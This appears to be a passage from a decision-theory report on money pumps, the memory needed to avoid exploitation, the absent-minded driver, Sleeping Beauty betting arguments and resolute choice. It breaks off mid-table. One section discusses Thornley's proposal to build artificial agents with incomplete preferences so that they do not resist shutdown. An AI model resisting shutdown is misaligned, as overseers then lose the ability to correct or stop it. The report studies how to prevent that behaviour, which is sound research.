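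An agent without foresight can end up unable to follow the rule. Suppose the woman exchanges her egg for a sealed box that she expects to contain the album. When she opens it, she learns that she must instead take back the egg and lose either one dollar or two. She has already turned down keeping the egg at no loss, which is better than either option, so the rule excludes both.

This can't happen in a swap sequence, where refusing always leaves the agent with what it holds. The following argument and the memory counts after it are original to this report. Suppose an agent has transitive preferences, always accepts strict improvements, refuses anything worse than what it holds, and accepts other offers only if the rule allows them. An option counts as turned down if the agent has refused it or swapped it away.

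1. At the start, the agent has turned nothing down. So it has turned down nothing that it prefers to its current holding. The remaining steps show that this stays true after every offer.
2. Suppose it prefers the offer to its holding. If it had turned down something even better than the offer, then by transitivity it would prefer that option to its holding too, and there is no such option. So the rule allows it to accept. The option it swaps away is worse than the one it gains.
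3. Suppose it prefers its holding to the offer. It refuses, and what it has refused is worse than what it keeps.
4. Suppose it prefers neither. Then it can accept or refuse without going against its preferences. It accepts only if it has turned down nothing better than the offer. In either case, it still holds something to which it prefers no option that it has turned down.

The agent either still holds its starting option or remembers turning it down, so it can't end with a souring (a worse version) of that option. It doesn't need to know what offers are coming or how it will respond to them. In a swap sequence, a good enough memory can therefore replace both the knowledge and the foresight that Thornley's proof requires.

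Transitivity is harder to give up. In the Standard Money Pump, the agent with cyclic preferences swaps A for C, and the exploiter then offers it B. The agent prefers B to C, but it has turned down A, which it prefers to B, so the rule requires it to keep C. It avoids exploitation and reaches the same outcome as it would have by backward induction, but it has to act against a preference.

In the pump with repeated offers, the same agent can't follow the rule. It swaps A for C and then refuses B. At the third stage, the exploiter offers B again. If the agent accepts, it chooses B, which is worse than the A it gave up. If it refuses, it chooses C, which is worse than the B it had already refused.

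Acyclic preferences aren't enough either. The agent that Thornley's reader described prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A and C. If it picks C over A and is then offered B, the rule makes it refuse, because it has turned down A, which it prefers to B. It therefore keeps C, even though it prefers B to C.

### How much the agent must remember

An agent that follows the rule only has to remember the best options it has turned down. If the woman has turned down both A and A−, she can forget A−, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A.

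Suppose the options form w chains. The agent ranks the m options within each chain but can't rank any option in one chain against any option in another. For each chain, its record contains either nothing or the best option it has turned down, which makes m + 1 possibilities. The whole record can therefore take

(m + 1)^w

different forms, and the agent needs a memory state for each. Two chains of three options, such as A, A−, A−− and B, B−, B−−, require 16 states, or 4 bits. If the agent can rank some options across the chains, the number can only fall, because the record then never has to contain both members of a ranked pair.

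| Chains | Options in each | Memory states | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,002,001 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | about 26 billion | 35 |

The second row could describe the egg and the album if the dealer can vary each price in one-dollar steps over a thousand-dollar range. Whether the record takes a lot of memory depends on how one measures it. Ten chains of ten options seem to require an unmanageable number of states, the measure used for Salant's automata, but the record can be written as a list with at most ten entries. The number of bits grows in proportion to the number of chains, while the number of states grows exponentially.

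The agent can do without some of these states. It never needs to record the worst option in a chain, since nothing in the chain is worse. (Salant's automaton omits a state in the same way.) If the agent can always see what it holds, it also needs no entry for the chain it is in. It will refuse anything worse than its holding anyway, and if it leaves the chain, it can record the option it gave up. Together, these two changes reduce the number of states to m^(w − 1). With two chains of three options, three states are enough.

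An agent can use more memory than this and still lose. Suppose the woman remembers only the last three options she turned down. She swaps the egg for the album, so the egg goes on her list. The dealer then offers her the album with a dollar less, with two dollars less, and with a dollar less again. She refuses each time, and the three refusals push the egg off the list. He then offers her the egg with a dollar less. Nothing on her list is better than that, so she may accept. In general, an exploiter can pump an agent that stores its last k refusals by first making k filler offers. The exploiter loses no money on these offers because the agent refuses them all. With six options, a list of up to three refusals can take as many as 259 forms, compared with 16 for the record that would have protected her.

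An agent with no memory at all must respond either at random or in the same way every time it holds the same item and gets the same offer. If it is ever willing to swap A for B and ever willing to swap B for A−, an exploiter can offer both swaps and leave it with A−. To be safe, it must always refuse at least one of them. It could refuse both and keep what it has, or it could trade in only one direction, accepting the album for the egg but never the reverse. In the second case, it would trade as if it preferred the album, though it doesn't. The agent with a record can swap the egg and the album in either direction on different occasions.

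An agent with room in memory for only some of the chains can combine the two policies. It keeps a record for those chains and swaps into them whenever the rule allows. It refuses to enter any other chain, so it never returns to one it has left, and nobody can sell it a worse version of what it had there.

The woman could also avoid keeping a record by completing her preferences. With a complete and transitive ranking, she could accept only strict improvements without passing up any swap she wanted. Gustafsson doesn't think completeness is too demanding for a limited mind. On his account, a preference is a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one compares the options. A calculator can add numbers without storing every sum, and an agent likewise needs only a compact method for ranking options when it meets them. This answers the worry about storage, but the woman has no method that ranks the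 egg against the album, and any she adopted might misrepresent what she cares about.

### A general rule for decision trees

In the two-door example, an agent may have to choose among plans as well as swaps. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends the idea to any finite decision tree, including trees with chance events. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it. An agent is opportunistic if it also avoids non-forcing pumps, so that it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain through choices that its preferences merely allow. He calls an agent with both properties invulnerable.

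Petersen doesn't assume that preferences are transitive. He assumes a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Writing x ≿ y for "x is at least as preferred as y", it says that

if x₁ ≿ x₂ ≿ … ≿ xₙ, then it is not the case that xₙ ≻ x₁.

Suzumura consistency rules out any cycle of preferences that contains a strict one, but it allows an agent to leave some options unranked. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires no more than this. He also proposes a rule for single choices, Strong Maximality. The agent discards every option that is worse than another by its own preferences, and then any option it considers just as good as one it has already discarded. Suppose it prefers A to B, finds B and C equally good, and can't rank A and C. It discards B and then C, which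 leaves A. Bradley proves that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds a reference to the past. At any node, the agent may follow a plan if

- the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
- no other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier node.

When the dealer offers the egg back for a dollar, B and A− both meet the first condition, since neither is preferred to the other. But while the woman still had A, of the plans leading to these two options, only the one leading to B was choiceworthy, so she keeps the album. The second condition only breaks ties between plans that meet the first. An agent that opens a box and finds two options, both worse than what it gave up, can therefore take the better one, whereas Thornley's rule would have permitted neither.

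Petersen proves that if there are no chance events, even a myopic agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is unexploitable when it uses Strong Maximality, though it may still drift into a loss as the woman did. Petersen also proves that if an agent with such preferences looks ahead in a tree it knows and uses the dynamic rule, it can reach all the endings that were strongly maximal at the start and no others, so it never ends with A− when A was available. This holds even for an agent that makes naive choices, because the second condition stops it from leaving its plan for something it had earlier ruled out.

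With chance events, the result for naive agents also requires that their preferences stay the same, that they value a plan by weighing what it would lead to in each event, and that the probability of an event not depend on what they plan to do afterwards. An agent that uses backward induction with the dynamic rule doesn't need the last assumption. Backward induction with ordinary Strong Maximality doesn't guarantee opportunism even without chance events. None of these theorems limits the agent's memory. To apply the second condition, the agent has to know which plans it could have followed earlier. An agent that has the whole tree and knows its position can work this out instead of storing it, but an agent with imperfect recall may not know its position.

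Petersen also considers agents that don't know the whole tree. Suppose the woman swaps the egg for the album without foreseeing that the dealer might offer the egg back for a dollar. Before the trade, she could have ended with either A or B. If she then applies the rule to everything she has been offered, she will always keep B rather than take A−, although she has no preference between them. Petersen calls this kind of narrowing "trammelling". He proves that it is limited if preferences are transitive and the options fall into separate classes, with every pair ranked inside a class and no pair ranked across classes. The best option in each class then always remains open, whatever the agent has turned down. The egg and the album don't quite fit these conditions, because the woman would surely prefer the egg to the album with a million dollars less.

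The limit matters to Petersen because he is defending a proposal by Thornley that relies on preferences with gaps to create artificial agents that don't resist being shut down. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objected that the agent chooses a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences in favour of that plan. He cared about how a system that people want to be able to shut down would behave, not about which plans it might equally well have chosen.

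Petersen replied that no complete ranking would predict the agent's choices in general. Suppose A+ is better than A, B+ is better than B, and the agent can't rank any version of A against any version of B. Offered A, A+ and B, it will take A+ or B, which is consistent with indifference between the two. But if it were indifferent, it would always take B+ when offered A+, B and B+, whereas this agent might take A+. The example shows that the agent still can't rank the two kinds of option when it faces a new choice. It doesn't cover how the agent completes a plan it has already started, and Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal contains further requirements for that purpose.

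### Why a lost option should matter now

Gustafsson would object to the woman's reason for keeping the album. When the dealer offers the egg back for a dollar, she can no longer have A, so it is a sunk cost. According to Decision-Tree Separability, only B and A− should matter to her, and she doesn't prefer B to A−. She might keep B because giving up A made sense only if she did, but Gustafsson sees no reason why she should care at this point whether her earlier choice was rational.

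He thinks the mistake lies in the first swap, because that is where she gave up the egg, which she prefers to A−. In the second swap she gave up only the album, which she doesn't prefer to A−. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later. So if the first swap is irrational when she goes on to take A−, it is also irrational when she keeps the album, and she should refuse it even if she is certain she would stop there.

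An agent that takes this precaution avoids the Single-Souring pump, but Gustafsson presents another pump against it, the Precaution Money Pump. The agent starts with A, and accepting an offer ends the sequence. A−− is slightly worse than A−, B− is slightly worse than B, and the agent can't rank any version of A against any version of B.

| Choice node | Exploiter offers | Agent refuses | Agent accepts |
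|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Goes on to node 2 | Ends with A− |
| 2 | A−− | Goes on to node 3 | Ends with A−− |
| 3 | B | Goes on to node 4 | Ends with B |
| 4 | B− | Ends with A | Ends with B− |

At node 4 the agent might keep A or take B−. At node 3 it takes B, since refusing might leave it with B− and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to B. At node 2 it might choose either A−− or B. At node 1, refusing might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which it doesn't prefer to A−. So it accepts A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing, and Gustafsson bases his case for completeness on it.

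An agent that follows Thornley's rule has no reason to pay. If it refused B at node 3, it would also refuse B− at node 4 and keep A. At node 2 it would refuse A−−, having already turned down A−. It can therefore foresee at node 1 that refusing will leave it with A or B, neither of which is worse than A−. The pump's success therefore depends on whether the agent may let its earlier refusals influence its later choices.

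Gustafsson treats such policies as a form of resolute choice, which he calls the Conservative Approach. The agent sticks to its earlier plans where its present preferences leave the matter open. Defenders can reply that the rule only selects among choices the agent's preferences already permit. The woman has to choose somehow between the album and the egg with a dollar less. If she may toss a coin, which has nothing to do with the merits of either, it is hard to see why she may not consult her memory of the egg. Consulting her memory also saves her the dollar she would sometimes lose by tossing a coin. She doesn't have to do anything she would prefer not to do, unlike a resolute agent whose plan opposes its present preferences.

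This reply establishes that she may follow the rule, but not that she would be irrational to break it. Gustafsson argues that if neither swap is irrational in itself, it is hard to see how the two together could be. Rabinowicz suggests a way. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. Swapping A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is an improvement on the second. But both rankings put A above A−, so the two swaps together leave the agent worse off on either ranking. Gustafsson answers that the example relies on myopic choice, and that a requirement violated only by the whole sequence doesn't guide the agent at any particular moment. A record of refused options would guide the agent at the second swap, but only if Decision-Tree Separability is false.

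The dispute matters less to Thornley, who wants to predict whether capable artificial agents will have complete preferences. If they can follow the rule easily, the threat of losing money gives them little reason to fill the gaps in their preferences. An agent that can't keep the record has more reason to fill them, because it can avoid the loss only by always refusing one of the two swaps.

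## Forgetting where one is

The woman with the egg could forget what she had given up, but she always knew what she held and what the dealer was offering. An agent with imperfect recall loses information it once had about its earlier choices or position, so it may not know which choice it is facing. It can then want to abandon its plan even though its preferences are complete, transitive and fixed, nothing unexpected has happened, and nobody is trying to exploit it.

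### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. He has to take the second exit off the highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He can't leave himself a reminder.

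Suppose first that his plan has to be either "exit" or "continue". Exiting gives him 0 and continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting would then give him 0 or 4 with equal chances, an average of 2, so he wants to exit. Yet if he exits at intersections, he can't have passed one already, so he must be at the first, where exiting gives him 0, the worst outcome.

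He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability q at each intersection, he gets home with probability q(1 − q) and reaches the motel with probability q². The trip is worth

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²,

which is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He then gets home on two trips in nine, sleeps at the motel on four and ends up in the disastrous area on three.

Randomizing helps because getting home takes two different actions, and a fixed rule makes the driver do the same thing at both intersections. He has to randomize separately at each one. If he tossed a single coin in the bar to decide between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff would be only the average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit the general result to a 1957 paper by Isbell. If an agent can't pass through two indistinguishable nodes on the same path, its expected payoff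 is a straight-line function of each probability it sets, so some fixed choice is always at least as good as randomizing. The driver's q applies twice on one trip, which produces the q² term, so the best value of q can lie between 0 and 1.

Imperfect recall doesn't have to come from a bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might have a perfect picture of every intersection he has passed and still be unable to work out that he is now at the seventeenth.

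### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3, and he reaches an intersection. Over many trips he would reach the first intersection every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so three in five of his visits would be to the first. He therefore gives a probability of 3/5 to being there. If he now sets a new probability p for this intersection and any later one, he expects

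(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

The second bracket is his expected payoff if he is already at the second intersection, where exiting gives 4 and continuing gives 1. By this calculation, his plan of p = 2/3 is worth 1.6, but the best choice is p = 1/3, which is worth 1.8. He now wants to exit with twice the probability he planned.

A driver who gives in to this at every intersection continues with probability 1/3. His expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is then 1, the same as if he always drove on to the motel. Unlike Strotz's consumer, he hasn't changed how he weighs the outcomes. He also hasn't learned anything unexpected, since he knew he would reach an intersection.

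He would revise his new plan too. If he continues only a third of the time, three-quarters of his visits are to the first intersection, and with that belief he wants to continue half the time. Further revisions bring him closer to 4/9, the only probability that he would not want to change. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a plan time consistent. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, less than the 1.33 of his original plan. For an agent with perfect recall, the best plans and the time-consistent plans are the same.

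### What the driver can control

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency here. In their view, the driver at an intersection can choose only what he does there, so he has to treat his choice at the other intersection as given. He might, for example, expect that choice to follow the plan.

- If he exits now, he gets 4 if he is at the second intersection and 0 if he is at the first. On average he gets 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
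- If he continues now from the first intersection, he will exit at the second a third of the time, so he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. On average he gets 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Any mixture of exiting and continuing is therefore worth 8/5 too, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* gives the calculation for any plan. If he expects to continue with probability q at the other intersection, continuing now is worth (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) more than exiting. This difference is zero only at q = 2/3.

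This keeps the driver from abandoning the best plan, but it may also keep him in a bad one. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. He should always continue. But if he expects to exit at every intersection, he will conclude that he is at the first one and that if he continued, he would take the second exit and get 0. So he exits and gets 1.

The reply also works only if the driver can randomize. If he can't, he wants to exit here when he expects to continue at the other intersection, and to continue here when he expects to exit there. In the post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai lists this among the drawbacks of the approach and asks why the driver shouldn't simply remember or recompute the plan he made at the start and follow it. In their response to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein say that the paradox is strongest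 when the driver can't randomize, and that he may well be unable to.

The main disagreement is over whether a driver who changes his mind now should expect to have changed it at the other intersection too. Aumann and colleagues think that controlling the other choice would take wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" convinces him that he changes his mind only once, when he will face identical circumstances again. I think the answer depends on what the driver can do. He controls the later choice if his car has a dial that sets his probability of exiting for the rest of the trip, but not if he just turns the wheel.

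The puzzle remains even with the dial. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar case, in which a computer program works out the driver's strategy and then lets him replace it with another. If he expects to leave the program alone, he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5, and switching to p = 1/3 looks better. If he expects to switch whenever he gets the chance, he would have switched at the first intersection, so he must be there now, and the original plan is best.

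### What the driver should believe

The dispute concerns the driver's beliefs as well as what he controls, because the calculation by Aumann and colleagues works only if he assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first intersection. He gets that figure by counting visits to intersections, but he could count trips instead. A third of his trips end at the first exit, and on those he is certainly at the first intersection. On the other two-thirds he reaches both intersections, and he could divide that probability equally between them. The probability of being at the first is then 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prefer to count visits but find both methods reasonable.

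Joseph Halpern assumes instead that the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first intersection, so a driver who reconsiders knows where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein object to this inference. If the driver can conclude from wanting to change his plan that he is at the first intersection, they don't see why he should conclude the same from being content with it.

The table shows what the driver wants to do at an intersection if he has planned to continue with probability 2/3 and keeps his belief fixed while comparing the alternatives.

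| Probability of being at the first intersection | If he sets all remaining choices | If he sets only this choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3/5 | Continue with probability 1/3 | Anything, so the plan stands |
| 2/3 | Continue with probability 5/12 | Continue for certain |
| 1 | Continue with probability 2/3, so the plan stands | Continue for certain |

The driver keeps the plan in two of the six cases. If he counts trips but controls only his present choice, he always continues, which reduces the value of his trip from 4/3 to 1.

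Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, thinks the mistake is putting two nodes from the same path into one group. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may have to act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both behave alike, they continue with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein note that the new game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. This equilibrium is worth 2 on average, more than the driver can get, because he can't make his two selves behave differently.

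### Odds that change without news

*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) illustrates an odd consequence of counting visits with a passenger who makes no driving decisions. The car exits at each of two identical intersections with probability 1/2, so it passes both a quarter of the time. At the start and at each intersection, someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start the ticket is worth $25, so he refuses it. At an intersection, he gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first, where the ticket is worth $25, and 1/3 to being at the second, where it is worth $50. On average it is worth about $33, so he buys it.

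Knowing from the start that he would reach an intersection and buy a ticket there didn't give him a reason to buy one immediately, because buying at every intersection differs from buying at the start. Half the time the car takes the first exit, and he loses $30. A quarter of the time it takes the second, and he loses $60. A quarter of the time it passes both, and he wins $200 on two tickets that cost $60. On average he gains $5, because he tends to hold more tickets when they are more likely to pay. He is therefore right to rely on his higher valuation on the road when buying tickets there.

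The driver's valuation changes in the same way. At the bar, he would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at an intersection he would refuse it because he now expects 8/5. That figure is an average over visits to intersections, so a trip that reaches both is counted twice, although he receives only one payoff for it. A commenter on Wei Dai's post calculated that a driver who maximizes this average would continue about 53 per cent of the time, which lowers the trip's value, as judged from the bar, to about 1.28.

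### Betting against someone who forgets

An exploiter can turn this confusion about counting into a sure profit. The usual example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) credits to Elga. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

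Christopher Hitchcock devised a pair of bets against halfers. With the stakes given in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), Beauty pays $15 before the experiment for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 if the coin landed heads. A halfer thinks each bet is fair.

| Bet | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
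| Before the experiment, on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday, on heads | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday, on heads | Asleep, no bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

She loses $5 either way. A thirder avoids this loss because she thinks the second ticket is worth only about $6.67. Piccione and Rubinstein had already found what they called a sort of "money pump" with the same structure. Their agent wins $1.10 in the case that corresponds to heads and otherwise loses $1 each time it accepts. If it reasons like a halfer, it always accepts and loses 45 cents on average.

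*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* supports the thirder with the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose Beauty can bet on tails at even odds whenever she wakes. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − f and tails multiplies it by (1 + f)². The best fraction is 1/3, the same fraction the Kelly criterion recommends for a single even-odds bet on tails by someone who thinks tails has a probability of 2/3.

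### Is the credence to blame?

Hitchcock's argument assumes that Beauty should accept a bet whenever her credence makes it look fair. *When betting odds and credences come apart*, by Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, rejects this assumption. Beauty makes the bet twice if the coin landed tails, so the number of bets depends on the outcome she is betting on. A halfer who knows that she will answer the same way whenever she wakes can see that accepting wins $10 if the coin landed heads and loses $20 if it landed tails. She therefore refuses the bet, and she can still believe that heads has a probability of 1/2.

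A thirder who reasons like this can be led into a sure loss, because she counts the second awakening twice. Suppose that before the experiment, the bookie sells her a ticket for $12.50 that pays $25 if the coin lands heads. Whenever she wakes, the bookie offers her another ticket for $15 that pays $20 if the coin landed tails. Buying this second ticket every time loses $15 in total if the coin landed heads and gains $10 if it landed tails. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3, so she expects to gain about $1.67 and accepts. Together, the bets lose her $2.50 whichever way the coin lands.

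In these examples, the bookie profits when Beauty's beliefs don't match what she takes herself to be choosing. The halfer is safe if she evaluates all her bets together, and the thirder is safe if she evaluates only the present one. Aumann and colleagues also need the thirder's combination for the driver, who counts visits and controls only his present choice.

The halfer's way out may not work in every case. It follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one should expect given that one performs it. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) argues that people who follow this theory are certain to lose in a variant of the problem, whether they are halfers or thirders.

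Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, think that Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock's argument fails, but they doubt the argument for other reasons. They offer a new set of bets to support the answer 1/3. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, also reaches 1/3 while keeping the standard rules for updating beliefs.

### When forgetting is an excuse

The halfer can't blame her loss on the drug. The bookie makes the same offer whenever she wakes, so he doesn't need to know what day it is or how the coin landed. She also knows the whole set-up each time, so she could work out that accepting will cost her money.

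Other losses do depend on what the agent has forgotten. Suppose a woman sees a coin land heads, and a bookie sells her a ticket for $99 that pays $100 if it did. Overnight she forgets both the coin and the ticket. In the morning he sells her a ticket for $49 that pays $100 if the coin landed tails. She has paid $148 and gets $100 back. If the coin had landed tails, he would have sold her a $99 ticket on tails and then a $49 ticket on heads, so she was certain to lose $48. But the scheme works only if the bookie remembers how the coin landed, so she lost to someone who knew more, as did the man who sold his sealed envelope.

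Her case matters for Reflection, the principle that present credences must match estimates of future ones. On the evening of the toss she is certain of heads but expects to be unsure the next day, so she violates Reflection. Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who does so is open to a series of bets that guarantees a loss, and some philosophers have replied that something must be wrong with arguments of this kind (Rescorla 2016, *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*). It would be strange if she were irrational simply for knowing that she will forget.

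Briggs doesn't reject all such arguments. On this view, an argument's force depends on whether the bets reveal incoherence, and bets spread over time may or may not do so. *Diachronic Dutch Books* describes Briggs's "suppositional test" for telling arguments that reveal incoherence from those that don't. *person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post about thought experiments by Frank Arntzenius, treats the beliefs of one's past self as just another source of information. On that view, the woman should base her credence on what she knows in the morning, and she hasn't broken any rule by losing evidence overnight.

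The guarantee for swap sequences still holds when the agent forgets something, provided that forgetting doesn't change the value of its options. A contract with a fixed salary meets this condition, but the woman's tickets don't, because how much she would pay for them depends on what she remembers.

### Forgetting on purpose

Forgetting can also help an agent. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* finds that in some variants of the driver's problem, an agent with more information may do worse than one with less, even though no other player is involved. The benefit of forgetting is easier to see when there are other players, because they may treat an agent differently if they know what it will forget.

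Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that erases chosen memories. Whoever takes it remembers taking it, and the other players see them take it. Such a pill could help people sell information. A buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but once he has seen it he has no reason to pay. If he takes a pill that will erase the secret unless he buys it, the seller can safely show it to him.

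The pill replaces a promise the buyer couldn't credibly make. Unlike Strotz's consumer when he precommits, the buyer keeps all his options but gives up the information he would need to take advantage of the seller.

Schlegel and Sun suggest that forgetting could also help a monopolist who can't resist cutting his price. Suppose he has two customers, one willing to pay $10 and the other $4, and his goods cost him nothing. If he could commit to a single price, he would charge $10 and sell only to the first customer. But after that sale, he would want to cut the price to $4 for the second. If the first customer is patient and expects this, she waits for the lower price, and he earns $8 in total. Schlegel and Sun say he could restore his power over the price by committing to make no further sales, or by forgetting who has bought from him.

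But forgetting names may not be enough. If the seller knows that it is the second day and that keen customers buy on the first, he can infer who is left. In this example, he has a reason to keep the price at $10 only if he thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that his first customer hasn't bought yet. Below that, he expects to earn more by charging $4.

The other players also have to believe that he has really forgotten. People can't prove this, and a computer program might keep a hidden copy of the information. Schlegel and Sun think artificial agents could prove that they have forgotten by running inside secure hardware that lets outsiders check which program is running and deletes the information afterwards. They acknowledge that attackers have found ways to extract data from such hardware.

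### Not knowing which offer is the last

In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) shows that a negotiator can gain power by losing track of how far the talks have gone. In each round, the proposer suggests one of two plans, and the other player accepts or rejects it. If they don't agree by the last round, both get nothing.

For example, suppose there are two rounds and delay costs nothing. The proposer's favourite plan is worth 10 to her and 5 to the respondent, and his favourite is worth 10 to him and 5 to her. If he knows which round it is, he will accept her plan in the last round because 5 is better than nothing. She therefore has no reason to offer him anything else, and he may as well accept immediately.

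If he can't tell the rounds apart, there is an equilibrium in which he accepts her plan half the time. She offers it in the first round, and in the second she offers each plan with equal probability.

1. In the second round, she can expect 5 from offering her own plan, since he accepts it half the time. She also gets 5 from offering his plan, which he always accepts. So she is willing to choose at random.
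2. When he hears her plan, he gives a probability of 4/5 to being in the first round, because he always hears it there but hears it in the second round of only a quarter of negotiations.
3. If he rejects it in the first round, he can expect 6.25 from the second. If he rejects it in the second, he gets nothing. On average, rejecting is worth 4/5 × 6.25 = 5, the same as accepting, so he too is willing to choose at random.

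The respondent now gets 5.625 on average instead of 5, while the proposer gets 7.5 instead of 10. One negotiation in eight ends with no agreement. Wittbrodt also finds two other equilibria. In one, the proposer offers the respondent's favourite plan from the start because he would reject hers. In the other, he accepts her plan immediately, as he would with perfect recall.

These results rely on the assumption Aumann and colleagues made about the driver. The respondent chooses how to answer the current offer and takes his behaviour in the other round as given. Wittbrodt shows that he then acts exactly like someone who chose a single probability of acceptance before the talks began and used it throughout.

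Wittbrodt can therefore interpret absentmindedness as coarse planning, without any loss of memory. A bargaining committee might receive a mandate that specifies which proposals it may accept but not how many rounds remain. Its members know the date, but their instructions are the same on the last day as on the first, so the other side gains little by threatening to walk out.

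## Sticking to a plan

The absent-minded driver wanted to change his plan on the road, and Wei Dai asked why he shouldn't follow the plan he had made in the bar. The same question arises for an agent with cyclic preferences and a perfect memory. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays for A− because it expects to trade A away later. If it could plan to refuse every offer and rely on itself to do so, it would keep A for free.

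### How a resolute agent keeps A

The plan to refuse every offer conflicts with the agent's preferences only at node 3. At node 1 the agent refuses A− because it prefers A. At node 2 it refuses B because it prefers A and expects to keep it. But at node 3 it has to refuse C, although it prefers C to A and no other offer will follow. If it lacks the resolve to do this, it pays at node 1.

A resolute agent considers every ending it could reach, picks one worth choosing and then makes each move that leads there. Schwartz's rule excludes only A−, so the agent could also plan to refuse twice and take C. It would then have to stick to the plan at node 2, where it prefers B. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if the agent finds something worth choosing from the whole set, and "vicious" if it doesn't, in which case a resolute agent has no ending to plan for.

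The plan to keep A takes little memory, because "refuse everything" is a single instruction no matter how many offers follow. In the version of the pump with 100,000,002 offers, an agent that follows this plan doesn't have to reason back through any of them. A plan that mixes acceptances and refusals can require an entry for each offer and a count of the offers so far.

### McClennen's case for resolve

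Edward McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). An agent that uses backward induction treats its later choices as facts to predict and work around, which can leave it worse off. A resolute agent avoids this loss by coordinating its earlier and later choices.

One of McClennen's examples adapts Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her ill but won't kill her. The money will reach her account hours before she is due to drink, and she is free to change her mind once she has it. In McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether she can carry out the plan. By the afternoon she will have nothing to gain from drinking. If she considers only what lies ahead, she won't drink, so she fails the test. A resolute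 woman passes the test, receives the million dollars, and then drinks the toxin and becomes ill.

McClennen recommends keeping a plan only if both the agent's earlier and later selves can expect to benefit from a policy of doing so. The second volume of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* explains that, on his view, this gives the later self an incentive to honour the earlier self's resolve. The agent at node 3 seems to meet the condition, since it can have A with the policy but would have A− without it.

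David Gauthier, quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, gives a similar reason for keeping commitments. He argues that it can be rational to carry out a commitment one would now rather break, provided that one's life goes better than if one had made no commitment. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, applies the idea to whole societies. People could all gain from constitutional rules that really constrain them, but under standard theory, they can treat a rule only as a maxim, so they end up with a second-best outcome.

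### Five ways to keep the plan

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone explains how the agent refuses C. He considers six explanations. One of them, the Conservative Approach, doesn't help here because it lets an agent drop a plan whenever it prefers to. The table shows how the other five would work at node 3. The storage column is original to this report.

| How the agent is resolute | At node 3 | What it must store |
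|---|---|---|
| It acts against its preference | It prefers C but keeps A | The plan |
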